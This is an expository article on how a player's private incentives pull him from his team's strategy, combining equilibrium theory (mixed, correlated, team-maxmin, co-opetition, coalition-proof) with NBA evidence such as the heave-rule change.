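# When a player's incentives diverge from the team's strategy: opponent modelling, bounded rationality and group alignment in games between teams

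## Background: a joint plan, an opponent and a player with aims of his own

In basketball, soccer and ice hockey, a defender facing the player with the ball or puck has to guess what that player will do next. Suppose the attacking team has rehearsed a play in which the carrier draws the defender in and then passes to a teammate running at the goal. A defender who knows the play should cover the pass. But if the carrier is one goal short of a personal record, he may shoot instead, and a defender who has studied only the team's tactics will be badly placed to stop him.

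The rehearsed play is a *joint plan*, the strategy a team has chosen for all its members. The record is a *private incentive*, meaning anything a player personally gains or loses that the team's result does not include. A *deviation* is an action by one member that departs from the joint plan. To anticipate a deviation, the defender needs an *opponent model*, a rule for predicting another player's actions from assumptions about him and observations of him.

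In March 2003, Ricky Davis of the Cleveland Cavaliers gave a clear example of a player departing from his team's plan for an aim of his own. In the final seconds of a 122–95 win over Utah, he needed one more rebound for the first triple-double of his career (ten or more in each of three statistics). He shot at the basket Utah was attacking and missed on purpose so that he could catch the ball himself. The Cavaliers fined him for it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Davis Is Fined by Cavaliers for Stat Stunt*.

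A player who chases a personal total can still be following his team's plan. On March 10, 2026, Bam Adebayo of the Miami Heat scored 83 points against the Washington Wizards, the second-highest total in the history of the league. He took 43 shots and 43 free throws, and some critics accused him of padding his statistics. But as Michigan Public's *Bam Adebayo's 83-point night was one to remember* (2026) recounts, his teammates committed at least four fouls late in the game, with a big lead, to get the ball back to him. His coach challenged a foul call against him while 25 points ahead with under three minutes left. By then, feeding Adebayo was the joint plan, and the Wizards saw this and sent two, three and sometimes four defenders at him. Adebayo pursued a statistic as Davis had, but he did it by carrying out his team's plan rather than leaving it. An opponent therefore has to know the team's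 plan at that moment to judge whether a player is departing from it.

### The question and where it comes from

*Presenting Multiagent Challenges in Team Sports Analytics* (David Radke and Alexi Orchard, 2023) connects sports analytics with the study of multiagent systems, the branch of AI concerned with several decision-makers acting in one environment. It deals with invasion games, in which players enter the other team's territory and can interact anywhere on the playing surface. One open problem it presents to computer scientists is the defender's difficulty in predicting when an opponent's individual incentives will pull him away from his team's strategy.

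Radke and Orchard thought that an answer would require advances in game theory, bounded rationality and group alignment. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Bounded rationality, for which they cite the economist Herbert Simon, is the study of how people choose with limited time, information or computing power. Group alignment concerns how far a player acts for a group he belongs to. They added that utilities, the numbers game theory uses to describe what a player wants, may not be enough. This is the boldest part of the proposal, because standard game theory has no other way to describe a player's aims.

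The paper is also only a proposal. It appeared in a special track for speculative work at the 2023 International Conference on Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (AAMAS). The track's *Call for Blue Sky Ideas* limited papers to four pages plus references and promised freedom from the "result-oriented standards" of the main track. Radke and Orchard ran no experiment, so their remark about utilities is a conjecture that has to be tested against other people's evidence.

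Three and a half years later the problem is still open. Most game-theoretic studies of single moments in sport concern well-defined situations such as penalty kicks. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (Ide, Someya and colleagues, 2026) describes applications to individual players' decisions in real tracking data, which record where every player is throughout a match, as still limited. Ide, Someya and colleagues modelled each spell of possession as a game among all 22 players, fitted the model to 95 matches from Japan's J1 League, and compared it with a model that values each player's options independently. For players without the ball, the independent model ranked running forward as the best choice in 99.21% of the situations it assessed, while the most common best direction in the game model accounted for only 17.63%. A model that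 nearly always recommends running forward has clearly missed something about soccer, though more varied advice is not necessarily better.

Even so, this model cannot address Radke and Orchard's question. It identifies a player by his slot within one possession and does not follow him from match to match. The researchers also chose in advance how much each tactical result counts. The model can therefore estimate what a run is worth under a given set of tactical priorities, but it cannot represent a particular player's aims. It also does not compute an equilibrium, because a real possession has far too many positions and movements, whereas a game with two choices on each side is small enough to solve by hand.

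### The pass-or-shoot game

In game theory, a *player* is anyone whose choice affects the result, and an *action* is one of the things a player can choose. In the pass-or-shoot game, the carrier's actions are to pass or to shoot, and the defender's are to cover the pass or to cover the shot. They choose at the same time, so neither can react to the other's choice. The table gives the chance that the attack scores, using illustrative numbers.

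| | Defender covers the pass | Defender covers the shot |
|---|---|---|
| **Carrier passes** | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| **Carrier shoots** | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A player's *utility* for an outcome is a number that represents how strongly he prefers it to other outcomes. If the carrier cares only about whether his team scores, a goal can count as 1 and anything else as 0, and his expected utility from an action is then the chance that his team scores. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* presents utility as an abstract way of describing preferences. Those preferences need not be selfish, so a utility function can also describe a carrier who would rather see his teammate score.

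In a *zero-sum game*, whatever one side gains the other loses. Radke and Orchard treat a match between two teams as zero-sum, so a goal worth +1 to the attack is worth −1 to the defence. The pass-or-shoot game is also a small *adversarial team game*, in which several players on one side (here, the carrier and the teammate waiting for the pass) face an adversary.

A *best response* is a choice that gives a player the highest expected utility against what the others are doing. If the defender covers the shot, the carrier's best response is to pass, since 0.7 is higher than 0.2. If the defender covers the pass, the carrier should shoot, since 0.5 is higher than 0.3. This reasoning is circular. If the carrier always shoots, the defender will cover the shot, so the carrier should pass, so the defender should cover the pass, so the carrier should shoot. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a similar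 example, in which a fugitive must cross one of three bridges while an armed pursuer waits on the far bank. The pursuer can work out any reason the fugitive finds for picking a particular bridge.

A player can avoid being predictable by choosing actions at random in the right proportions. A *mixed strategy* gives each action a probability, as when a carrier passes or shoots at random on each attack. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing only their own. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player shows heads with probability one half.

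Here the proportions take a little algebra. Let *p* be the probability that the carrier passes. The attack then scores with probability

- 0.3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*) = 0.5 − 0.2*p* if the defender covers the pass;
- 0.7*p* + 0.2(1 − *p*) = 0.2 + 0.5*p* if the defender covers the shot.

A defender who knows *p* will choose the response with the lower scoring probability, so the carrier wants to make that lower probability as high as possible. As *p* rises, 0.5 − 0.2*p* falls and 0.2 + 0.5*p* rises, so the carrier does best where the two are equal, at *p* = 3/7. The attack then scores with probability 29/70, or about 0.414, whatever the defender does.

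The same steps work for the defender. Let *q* be the probability that he covers the pass. A pass scores with probability 0.7 − 0.4*q* and a shot with probability 0.2 + 0.3*q*. These both equal 29/70 again when *q* = 5/7. So in equilibrium the carrier passes 3/7 of the time, the defender covers the pass 5/7 of the time, and the attack scores about 41% of the time. An attack that always passed would score 30% of the time against a defender who knew it, and one that always shot would score 20%.

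The defender covers the pass on five attacks in seven, although the carrier passes on only three in seven, because an open pass is the most dangerous thing on the field. He chooses this proportion so that the carrier does equally well by passing or shooting, not to predict what the carrier will do. A defender who keeps to 5/7 needs no opponent model, since he holds the attack to 29/70 against any carrier, selfish or not. A model could help him do better. If he knew that this carrier was certain to shoot, he could cover the shot every time and bring the attack down to 0.2.

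The teammate's part depends on *correlated play*, in which members of a team tie their random choices to a shared signal. Suppose the teammate can either run into space for the pass or drag a second defender out of the way of the shot. If he and the carrier randomised separately, each choosing the pass with probability 3/7, their choices would match only 25 times in 49. A code word that the defender does not understand lets them match every time, while the defender still faces an unpredictable mix of passes and shots. The chances in the table assume this coordination. The arrangement is a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying his part of the signal.

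Because the plan is random, a deviation is hard to see from outside the team. The plan calls for a shot on four attacks in seven, so when a carrier hears the code word for "pass" and shoots anyway, the shot looks to the defender like any other. The carrier's teammate, however, knows at once that he has left the plan.

The solution also assumes that the carrier wants only a team goal. If the carrier also wants a personal record, the game is no longer zero-sum, because the record benefits the carrier without harming the defence any more than the goal does. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players* (2025) argues that an equilibrium can be unstable if whoever computes it ignores such differences between teammates.

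### Why a carrier might shoot when the call is to pass

If the code word was for a pass and the carrier shot, he may simply have wanted something that the team did not. Game theory handles this case most easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia takes an example from Plato about a soldier at the Battle of Delium. His own effort will probably not decide the battle, but staying may well get him killed, so he has a reason to run. If every soldier reasons this way, the line collapses, even though they would all have preferred that everyone stand. Armies responded by executing deserters, which made running at least as dangerous as staying. The Cavaliers' fine was a milder penalty with the same purpose.

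He may also have wanted what the team wanted and made a mistake. A carrier with half a second to decide may not notice which way the defender has moved. Such errors may not be purely random. Shooting when the defender has covered the shot lowers the chance of a goal from 0.7 to 0.2, while passing when he has covered the pass lowers it only from 0.5 to 0.3. We would expect a player who is trying to score to make the more damaging mistake less often, and quantal response models of error express this expectation as a formula.

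Or he may not have been weighing payoffs at all. Perhaps he shot out of habit, or because he is the captain and this team's captain always takes the last shot. Some theorists also hold that people in groups use team reasoning, which means they ask "what should we do?" and then do their part. A player who reasons like this could leave the rehearsed play out of loyalty, because he thinks the team would now want the shot. Radke and Orchard's doubt about utilities has the most force in cases like these.

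A single shot fits all of these explanations, but they lead to different forecasts. Suppose the carrier breaks his record with ten minutes left. If he left the plan to pursue the record, he should now return to it. If he was making mistakes, he will probably keep making them at about the same rate. If he shot because he was the captain and time was running out, the defender should use the time left to predict whether the carrier will shoot again.

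The explanations can also overlap in a single action, as they did for Davis. He had a private aim, which was to get a tenth rebound, but he made a mistake in pursuing it, because the league's rules did not allow him credit for either the shot or the rebound. An observer who inferred Davis's aim from what the shot could earn him would have found no motive.

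## When a private incentive makes a player leave the joint plan

A player's *gain from deviating* is the most he could add to his own utility by departing from the joint plan while everyone else, including the opponents, keeps the same strategy. A plan is stable if no member has a positive gain. When the plan is random, each member chooses after hearing his part of the signal, so he must have no positive gain after any signal he might hear. For example, a carrier who hears the code word for "pass" knows that his teammate is running into space, and he uses that knowledge when he compares passing with shooting.

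Suppose that the plan calls for action *a* from the player and actions *b* from his teammates with probability *x*(*a*, *b*). Let *u*(*a*, *b*) be the player's own utility when they all comply, given what the opponent is doing. The plan is stable if, for every player, every action *a* that he may hear and every alternative *a*′,

Σ *x*(*a*, *b*) × [*u*(*a*, *b*) − *u*(*a*′, *b*)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything his teammates might be doing. The bracket is what he loses by switching from *a* to *a*′. Obeying may turn out badly on some occasions, so long as it does not cost him on average.

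At the equilibrium of the pass-or-shoot game, a carrier who wants only a team goal only just meets this condition. A pass and a shot are equally likely to score, so his gain from deviating is exactly zero.

### A team with one utility

The economic theory of teams began with teams whose members have no private incentives. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) proposed to study organisations in steps, starting with "a particularly simple form of organization" that he called a team. His 1972 book with Roy Radner, quoted in *Economic Analysis of Teams* (2006), defines a team as an organisation whose members have only common interests. Radner (2018) adds that they also share beliefs but may have different information. Their problem is who should know what and who should decide what. The economist Theodore Groves observed that such a team has no incentive problem because its members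 have no conflict of interest.

*Team-Maxmin Equilibria* (von Stengel and Koller, 1997) studies a team of this kind playing against an adversary. The members can agree on their strategies beforehand, but each must then randomise separately. In a *team-maxmin equilibrium*, they choose the mixed strategies that give the team the highest expected utility against an adversary who plays a best response. According to *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* (Anagnostides, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2023), the 1997 paper proved that every team-maxmin equilibrium of a game gives the team the same utility and that no Nash equilibrium gives it more. *On the team-maxmin equilibria* (Iimura, 2024) extended the proof that these equilibria exist to games with infinitely many strategies.

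If the members can also correlate their play, the corresponding solution is a *correlated team-maxmin equilibrium*. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, compares the two solutions using a game in which two teammates and an opponent each turn a penny to heads or tails, and the team wins 1 if all three match. When the teammates randomise separately, their best strategy is for each to show heads half the time. Both then show heads a quarter of the time and both show tails a quarter of the time, so the team wins 1/4 on average whatever the opponent does. If they toss one coin in secret and both copy it, they always match each other and match the opponent half the time, so the team wins 1/2 on average. Farina describes this arrangement as a set of envelopes, each containing full instructions for both players, from which the team draws one just before the game.

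The code word in the pass-or-shoot game works the same way. If an attack always fails when the carrier and his teammate do different things, their best strategy without a code word is to go for the pass every time. They then score 30% of the time, compared with 41% when they use a code word.

In *Team-maxmin equilibrium*, Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2017) call the ratio between the two values the *price of uncorrelation*. It is about 1.38 here and 2 in the penny game. They proved that with *n* players, including the adversary, and *m* actions each, its maximum is *m*ⁿ⁻². For three players with two actions each, the maximum is 2, which the penny game reaches.

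Teammates learn things during a match that they may not be able to pass on. Celli and Gatti (2018), in *Computational Results for Extensive-Form Adversarial Team Games*, distinguished teams that can talk during play, only beforehand, or never. In the worst case, the loss from being unable to talk grows without limit as the game gets larger, but it was extremely small in the random games they tested. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) describes a team that can talk only beforehand as a single coordinator with imperfect recall. The coordinator moves for every member, but when moving for one of them must forget what only the others have seen.

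These results all depend on the members' shared utility, which makes the team equivalent to one player and its match with the adversary a two-player zero-sum game. A defender facing such a team therefore doesn't need to consider private aims. Shared utility also guarantees that the joint plan is stable once the team can correlate its play. Any change that one member makes alone is a change the coordinator could have made for the whole team. If it raised that member's utility, it would raise everyone's, and the original plan would not have been the best response.

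Celli and Gatti define a team as the largest set of players whose utilities agree at every outcome, so a carrier with a record to break does not count as a member of his own team. At AAMAS in 2026, Maddila, Sabbadin and Vinyals, in *Efficiently Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Multi-Adversarial Team Games*, still described the members of such a team as sharing a common objective.

### Teammates who want different things

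In *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players*, Youzhi Zhang drops the assumption that teammates share a utility function. Zhang is also thinking of countries. At the 2022 United Nations conference on biodiversity, most countries accepted the final deal, but the Democratic Republic of Congo did not, because the deal did not meet its demand for funding.

The main example extends the game of chicken, in which two players each choose to dare or chicken out. Here the two players are teammates facing an adversary. The adversary also has two actions, but one is always worse for him, so he never plays it. The table gives the teammates' utilities when he plays the other action, with player 1's utility first.

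| | Player 2 dares | Player 2 chickens out |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 dares** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Player 1 chickens out** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

The team's utility is the sum of the two players' utilities. To use the older methods, an analyst has to pretend that both players have the same utility, and the natural way to do this is to average their payoffs. The outcomes worth 7 and 2 then become 4.5 for each player. In the averaged game, chickening out is better whatever the other player does, since 4.5 beats 0 and 6 beats 4.5. The older methods therefore recommend that both chicken out, for a total of 12.

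With their real utilities, neither player wants to keep to the joint plan. If player 1 expects player 2 to chicken out, he can dare and get 7 instead of 6. Player 2 has the same incentive, but if both dare, each gets 0.

The game has three Nash equilibria. In two of them one player dares and the other chickens out, for a total of 9. In the third, each dares with probability 1/3, for a total of 28/3, or about 9.33. A team with a mediator can do better. Before play, the mediator (a coach, say) draws one of three outcomes at random and tells each player only his own part:

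- with probability 1/2, both chicken out;
- with probability 1/4, player 1 dares and player 2 chickens out;
- with probability 1/4, player 2 dares and player 1 chickens out.

A player told to dare knows that the other will chicken out. He gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying, so he obeys. A player told to chicken out does not know what the other was told. The probability that the other will also chicken out is 1/2 divided by 3/4, or 2/3. If he obeys, he expects (2/3 × 6) + (1/3 × 2) = 14/3. If he dares, he expects (2/3 × 7) + (1/3 × 0) = 14/3. Neither player gains by leaving the plan, so it is stable, and the team's expected total is (1/2 × 12) + (1/2 × 9) = 10.5.

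The plan works because a player who dares when told to chicken out risks colliding with a teammate who is also daring, and that risk is just large enough to deter them. If the mediator told both players to chicken out in more than half of plays, each would dare instead. The team therefore gives up 1.5 of its ideal payoff of 12 so that its members will follow the plan.

Zhang calls this kind of solution a *Co-opetition Equilibrium*. It has to meet two conditions:

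- the adversary's strategy is a best response to the team's correlated plan;
- given the adversary's strategy, no team member has a positive gain from deviating from any instruction he might receive.

The second condition is the inequality at the start of this section. The first condition treats the adversary differently from the team because no mediator can give an opponent instructions. Another of Zhang's examples shows how much a team can lose by ignoring this. If everyone, including the adversary, obeyed the mediator, the team's expected payoff would be 5.25. But the adversary does better by responding to the team's overall mix, which leaves the team with 1.5.

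Every finite game between a team and one adversary has at least one Co-opetition Equilibrium, but finding one may be slow. When everyone moves once and at the same time, the difficulty of finding each solution is as follows.

| Solution | Shared utility? | Shared signal? | Difficulty of computing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team-maxmin equilibrium | Yes | No | NP-hard |
| Correlated team-maxmin equilibrium | Yes | Yes | A linear program |
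| Any Co-opetition Equilibrium | Not required | Yes | PPAD-complete |
| The Co-opetition Equilibrium that is best for the team | Not required | Yes | NP-hard |

A linear program maximises a weighted sum subject to limits on other weighted sums, and computers can solve it quickly. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. PPAD-complete problems, such as finding a Nash equilibrium in a two-player game, always have a solution, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case.

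These labels describe how the computation required grows with the size of the game, and even a linear program can become too large. Basilico and colleagues point out that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of teammates. If each of a soccer team's eleven players had ten options, the team would have a hundred billion joint actions.

An ordinary correlated equilibrium can be computed with a linear program even when players have different utilities. Different utilities make the team problem much harder because of the adversary. A teammate's gain from deviating depends on the team's probabilities multiplied by the adversary's, and both are unknown, so the constraints are no longer linear.

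Zhang identifies one class of zero-sum games in which this difficulty disappears. In these games, whenever a player changes action, the player's own utility changes in fixed positive proportion to the team's. The team can then act as a single player again, and a linear program finds its best equilibrium. A carrier who gets a bonus for every team goal would meet this condition, but one who gets a bonus only for his own goals would not.

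Zhang also defines a *Price of Ignoring Heterogeneity*, the utility a team loses by planning as though its members shared one utility. It is the difference between two utilities, so in the chicken example, where the team could have had 10.5 but ends up with 0, it is 10.5. In the proof, Zhang calls it infinite, which would make sense for the ratio 10.5/0 but not for a difference.

The figure of 0 is also pessimistic, because it applies only if both players leave the plan at once, each supposing that the other will stay. If only one leaves, the team gets 9 and the loss is 1.5. And two daring players would not stay at 0, because either could raise his utility to 2 by backing down. The example does show that the averaged plan is unstable, but how much the team loses depends on what the players do next, which the equilibrium calculation does not determine.

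In matches between two full teams, Zhang's results carry over if each member's utility is proportional to the team's. Otherwise, the best strategy for a team may conflict with what is best for its members, and there may be no equilibrium in which each team as a whole also plays a best response. Schulman and Vazirani showed in *The duality gap for two-team zero-sum games* that even when teammates all want the same thing, a game with more than one player on each side may not have a single value, because a team can benefit from committing to its strategy last.

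### A bonus for the carrier's own goals

The carrier in the pass-or-shoot game now values a goal of his own at 1.5 and a goal by his teammate at 1. The defender does not know this and still covers the pass 5/7 of the time. A pass is worth 29/70 to the carrier, or about 0.414, and a shot is worth 1.5 times as much, or about 0.621. When he hears the code word for "pass", he therefore gains about 0.207 by shooting instead, so he shoots on every attack. A much smaller bonus would have had the same effect, because passing and shooting were worth exactly the same to him without it.

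His team does not suffer at first, because this defender's mix holds scoring to 41% whatever the carrier does. You could not see the problem from the goals alone. But the carrier has become predictable. If the defender notices this and the carrier does not realise, the defender can cover the shot every time and cut scoring to 20%.

The result is different if the bonus is *common knowledge*, meaning that both players know about it, know that the other knows, and so on. The carrier can no longer expect to get away with shooting every time. He will mix only if a pass and a shot are worth the same to him. With *q* as the probability that the defender covers the pass, this requires

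0.7 − 0.4*q* = 1.5 × (0.2 + 0.3*q*),

so *q* = 8/17, or about 0.47. The defender covers the shot more often than before, as one would expect against a player who likes to shoot.

The carrier, however, passes as often as he would without the bonus. The defender cares only whether the attack scores, so the bonus does not change his utility, and he is still willing to mix only if the carrier passes 3/7 of the time. If the carrier shot more often, the defender would always cover the shot, and the carrier would then prefer to pass. When the carrier passes 3/7 of the time, the attack scores 29/70 of the time whatever the defender does, so the team's result does not change.

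| Situation | Carrier passes | Defender covers the pass | Attack scores | Carrier's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier has the bonus but keeps to the plan | 3/7 | 5/7 | 0.414 | 0.533 |
| Only the carrier knows of the bonus | 0 | 5/7 | 0.414 | 0.621 |
| The defender alone notices the shooting | 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.300 |
| The bonus is common knowledge | 3/7 | 8/17 | 0.414 | 0.512 |

In this kind of equilibrium, each side's proportions depend on what the other side wants. The carrier shoots 4/7 of the time with or without a bonus, so a defender can't detect the bonus by counting shots, but could learn more from the success rates. Without the bonus, passes and shots both lead to a goal about 41% of the time. With it, passes succeed about 51% of the time and shots only 34%. A shot then succeeds two-thirds as often as a pass because the carrier values a goal from a shot one and a half times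 as much.

The table also shows that knowing about the bonus helps the defender only if his knowledge is secret. He then gives up 0.2 instead of 0.414. If his knowledge is not secret, he gives up 0.414, the same as if he had never heard of the bonus. The carrier is worse off when everyone knows about his bonus than when only he does, but his team scores just as often.

This works only while the bonus is moderate. If the carrier valued his own goals at more than 3.5, he would shoot even against a defender certain to cover the shot, and his team would score 20% of the time. Private incentives can also discourage a shot, as when a missed last-second heave counted against an NBA player's shooting percentage. If the carrier valued his own goals at less than 0.6, he would always pass, and his team would score 30% of the time. Between these limits, a commonly known private incentive changes the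 defender's behaviour but not the carrier's.

The calculation holds only if the teammate adjusts in time when the carrier switches. If the teammate has already run into space, nobody has drawn the second defender away, and a shot will score less often than it does in the calculation. Against a defender who covers the pass 5/7 of the time, the carrier with the 1.5 bonus gains from shooting against the plan only if the shot scores more than 0.414/1.5, or about 28%, of the time. Below that rate, he does better to follow the code word, so the original plan remains stable despite the bonus. As in the chicken game, the risk of a mismatch with teammates can keep a member from leaving a correlated plan.

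### Players who leave together

So far each player has considered leaving the plan by himself. Two forwards who are both chasing records might instead agree to pass only to each other, and a plan that is stable against either one alone may not be stable against the pair.

In 1959 the game theorist Robert Aumann proposed a stricter test. As *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) recounts, in a *strong equilibrium* no group of players of any size can make all its members better off by changing their strategies together. The mediator's plan in the chicken game fails this test because each player expects 5.25 from it, but each would get 6 if the two agreed beforehand to ignore the mediator and both chicken out.

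But neither could trust the other to keep the new agreement, since each would then gain by daring. B. Douglas Bernheim, Bezalel Peleg and Michael Whinston addressed this objection in 1987 with their *coalition-proof equilibrium*. It counts a joint deviation as a threat only if the deviation is itself stable, meaning that no smaller group within the coalition would want to leave it in turn. The mediator's plan in the chicken game passes this test when the test is applied to correlated plans. No stable plan gives the two players more than 10.5 in total, so they cannot switch to a stable plan that both prefer.

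The right test for a team depends on whether its members can bind themselves to a side agreement. If the two forwards will play together for years, either can punish the other for breaking the agreement, so a joint deviation that would collapse in a single match may last. Strong equilibrium is then closer to the right test.

That standard can be impossible to meet. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player is better off defecting whatever the other does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Both would gain by switching to cooperation together, so no strong equilibrium exists. The 2026 paper therefore seeks the plan that minimises the largest average gain any coalition could get by leaving. Such a plan always exists, but the paper shows that finding it is NP-hard when the players can correlate. Under the mediator's plan in the chicken game, the pair's average gain from leaving for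 the 6, 6 outcome is 0.75.

### Effort that nobody can see

A coach might try to remove his players' private incentives by changing how the team rewards them. Holmström (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that this has a limit when everyone can see what a team produces but not how hard each member worked. If the team divides exactly what it produces among its members, no rule for dividing it makes the efficient level of effort an equilibrium. The efficient level maximises the value of what the team produces minus what the effort costs its members.

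In a simple example, two players exert efforts *e*₁ and *e*₂ and together produce *e*₁ + *e*₂. Effort *e* costs the player who exerts it *e*²/2. The marginal output of effort is always 1 and its marginal cost is *e*, so the efficient level is 1 for each player. The team then produces 2, and if they split it equally, each receives 1 and has 0.5 left after the effort cost of 0.5.

Now suppose one player cuts his effort to 0.5. Output falls to 1.5 and his share to 0.75, but his effort costs him only 0.125, so he is left with 0.625, a gain of 0.125. His partner has the same reason to slack off, and in equilibrium both exert 0.5. Each is then left with 0.375, less than the 0.5 each would have had if both had worked at the efficient level. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which applies Holmström's model to teams of AI models, gives the general reason. A member who receives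 only a share of the return on his effort chooses how hard to work based on that share, even though the rest benefits the team.

Dividing the output more cleverly does not help, as Border (2004) explains in *Moral hazard in teams*. Suppose that both players are working at the efficient level and one of them slackens just enough to reduce output by a small amount, say 0.01. At that level, the effort he saves is worth almost exactly 0.01 to him, so the rule for dividing the output must cut his pay by at least about that much to deter him. But nobody can tell which player slackened, so the rule must cut both players' pay by 0.01 whenever output falls by 0.01. The cuts total 0.02, but a rule that always hands out exactly what the team produces can cut only 0.01, the amount by which output fell. Border also shows that rules with sudden jumps in pay have the same problem, a case that a simpler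 proof by calculus does not settle.

The solution is to give some of the output to someone outside the team. Suppose each player receives 0.9 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. When both exert an effort of 1, the outsider gets 0.2 and each player is left with 0.4 after the cost of effort. Neither slackens, because a player who does any less gets no pay. The players must also expect each other to work, since both doing nothing is also an equilibrium under this rule. To reach the target alone, a player would have to exert an effort of 2, at a cost of 2 for a reward of 0.9.

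Holmström's result also depends on the members' attitudes to risk. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, found that if members are risk-averse, a "massacre" contract can sometimes produce efficient effort without money leaving the team. When output is low, the contract fines every member but one, and the exempt member can receive the fines. The risk of being fined may be enough to keep everyone working.

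In sport, the theorem applies to effort more than to the choice between passing and shooting. The Cavaliers could see that Davis had shot at the wrong basket, so they could fine him without punishing his teammates. A coach can also see a carrier shoot when the call was to pass, but has much more trouble telling whether a forward who ran back slowly was tired or saving energy for the next attack.

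In professional cycling, a team's best plan also depends on how fit each rider is that day, which the riders know better than their managers. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) gives the example of the sprinter Mark Cavendish, who complained that on a day when he was strong and his team's leader was unwell, the team had its riders support the leader's bid for the overall title. If effort were the only thing hidden, an outsider who rewards or punishes the whole group could solve the problem, and so could a long relationship in which teammates can retaliate later. With either remedy, though, the managers still wouldn't know who was strongest that morning. Cavendish had a private interest in changing the plan, but on his account the change would also have helped the team.

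## Evidence from professional sport

The payoffs in the pass-or-shoot game include the carrier's bonus, so anyone can work out when he gains by leaving the plan. Researchers can't observe a real player's payoffs, so they look for moments when a private incentive changes and the team's interest does not. If the player's behaviour changes at the same time, the private incentive is probably the cause. The closest thing to an experiment of this kind in professional sport came from a change in how the NBA keeps its statistics.

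### The heave rule

A *heave* is a very long shot that a basketball player takes as time runs out in a quarter. About 4% go in, so at three points each, a heave is worth about 0.12 points to the team. Taking one carries almost no risk for the team, because the other side has no time left to use the ball after a miss. But it nearly always adds a miss to the player's record.

The size of that cost depends on how well he normally shoots. If he has made a fraction *p* of his *n* shots, taking a heave changes his percentage on average by

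(0.04 − *p*) / (*n* + 1).

A player who has made 40% of 300 three-point shots loses about 0.12 of a percentage point, and one who has made 30% loses about 0.09, so better shooters have more to lose. Stephen Curry, the best long-range shooter in the league's history, has always taken heaves anyway. According to the Denver sports site DNVR, his career three-point percentage would be about half a point higher if his misses from beyond half court had not counted.

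Many other players found ways not to shoot. Some released the ball a fraction of a second after the buzzer, so that they seemed willing but had no attempt recorded. Bleacher Report's *In the Age of Curry and Smarter Stats* concludes that players refused these shots to protect their shooting percentages. Some also had money at stake, because certain contracts reward a player for his percentage, as CBS Sports' *Richard Jefferson denounces cowardly NBA rule change* notes.

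Since the 2025-26 season, the NBA has counted these misses as attempts by the team, not the player. Fox Sports' *NBA 'Heave Rule' Allows Deep End-of-Quarter Shots Without Hurting Percentages* reports that the rule covers shots taken from at least 36 feet in the last three seconds of any of the first three quarters, on plays that began in the team's own half.

James Kemper and Noah Liptack used the rule change as a test in *Overcoming Misaligned Incentives* (2026), whose findings appear in Marginal Revolution's *Incentives matter, installment #1637*. They used play-by-play records from 2015-16 to 2025-26 to identify each time a player held the ball as a quarter ran out. Players heaved the ball 58% of the time before the rule and 94% of the time after it.

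Kemper and Liptack also compared the first three quarters with the fourth, where a miss still counts against the player. If long shots had become more popular in 2025-26 for reasons unrelated to the rule, players should have taken more of them in the fourth quarter too. Subtracting the fourth quarter's change from the change in the other three gives an estimate of the rule's effect. By this estimate, it was large and immediate.

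The case is useful because the rule changed only the entry in the player's own record. A heave was as likely to go in as before, it was still worth three points, and a miss still counted in the team's statistics. In terms of the pass-or-shoot game, the league removed the carrier's private payoff and left the table of scoring chances unchanged.

The league also announced that it wanted more heaves, and coaches passed this on. Darko Rajaković of the Toronto Raptors showed his players data from a trial in the G League, the NBA's development league, where heaves had risen by 44%. So a player might shoot because his coach has told him to, regardless of the effect on his shooting percentage.

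But publicity in 2025 cannot explain who held back before then. Reluctance was concentrated among efficient shooters and players in the last year of a contract, who had the most to lose from a worse percentage. This is the study's best evidence about motive. Kemper and Liptack also found that the rule had the least effect on players with little efficiency to protect. That fits the same motive but is weaker evidence, because those players were already taking most of their heaves, so anything that led the whole league to take nearly all of its heaves would have changed their behaviour least.

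The fourth quarter is also an imperfect comparison because the score gives players reasons to shoot or not that do not arise in the other quarters. A long shot at the end of the game can win a close one but is pointless in a rout. Players who get used to taking long shots at the end of the first three quarters may also carry the habit into the fourth, which would make the measured effect too small.

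League figures given to DNVR also show a rise, and a steeper one than the study found. Players attempted 151 heaves through November 2024 and 294 through November 2025, an increase of 95%. The study's rise from 58% to 94% of opportunities would by itself increase attempts by only 62%. The 58% is an average over ten seasons, so the rate just before the rule may have been lower. Players may also have begun hurrying into position for a shot they once avoided, which would create more opportunities.

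It is less clear that refusing a heave deviated from the joint plan. James Jones, the league's head of basketball operations, described "an unspoken understanding" in which nobody blamed the player, but Garrett Temple of the Raptors said it used to make him angry when teammates didn't shoot. Players on some teams may have been breaking the plan, while other teams may have quietly allowed an exception. The stakes were also tiny. If players turned down 42% of their chances, and each was worth 0.12 points, the team lost about 0.05 points per chance. A player who would sacrifice that much for his statistics might not sacrifice something worth more to the team, such as a good pass.

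### Fewer assists in the playoffs

Passing affects results far more than heaving does, but a selfish motive for not passing is much harder to isolate. In *Selfish Play Increases during High-Stakes NBA Games*, Uhlmann and Barnes (2014) measured cooperation by assists per field goal. A field goal is any basket other than a free throw, and an assist is a pass that leads directly to a field goal. They compared each playoff team's regular-season and playoff ratios from 2004-05 to 2012-13, a total of 144 pairs. The average fell from 0.59 to 0.54, a drop of more than one standard deviation of the ratio that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

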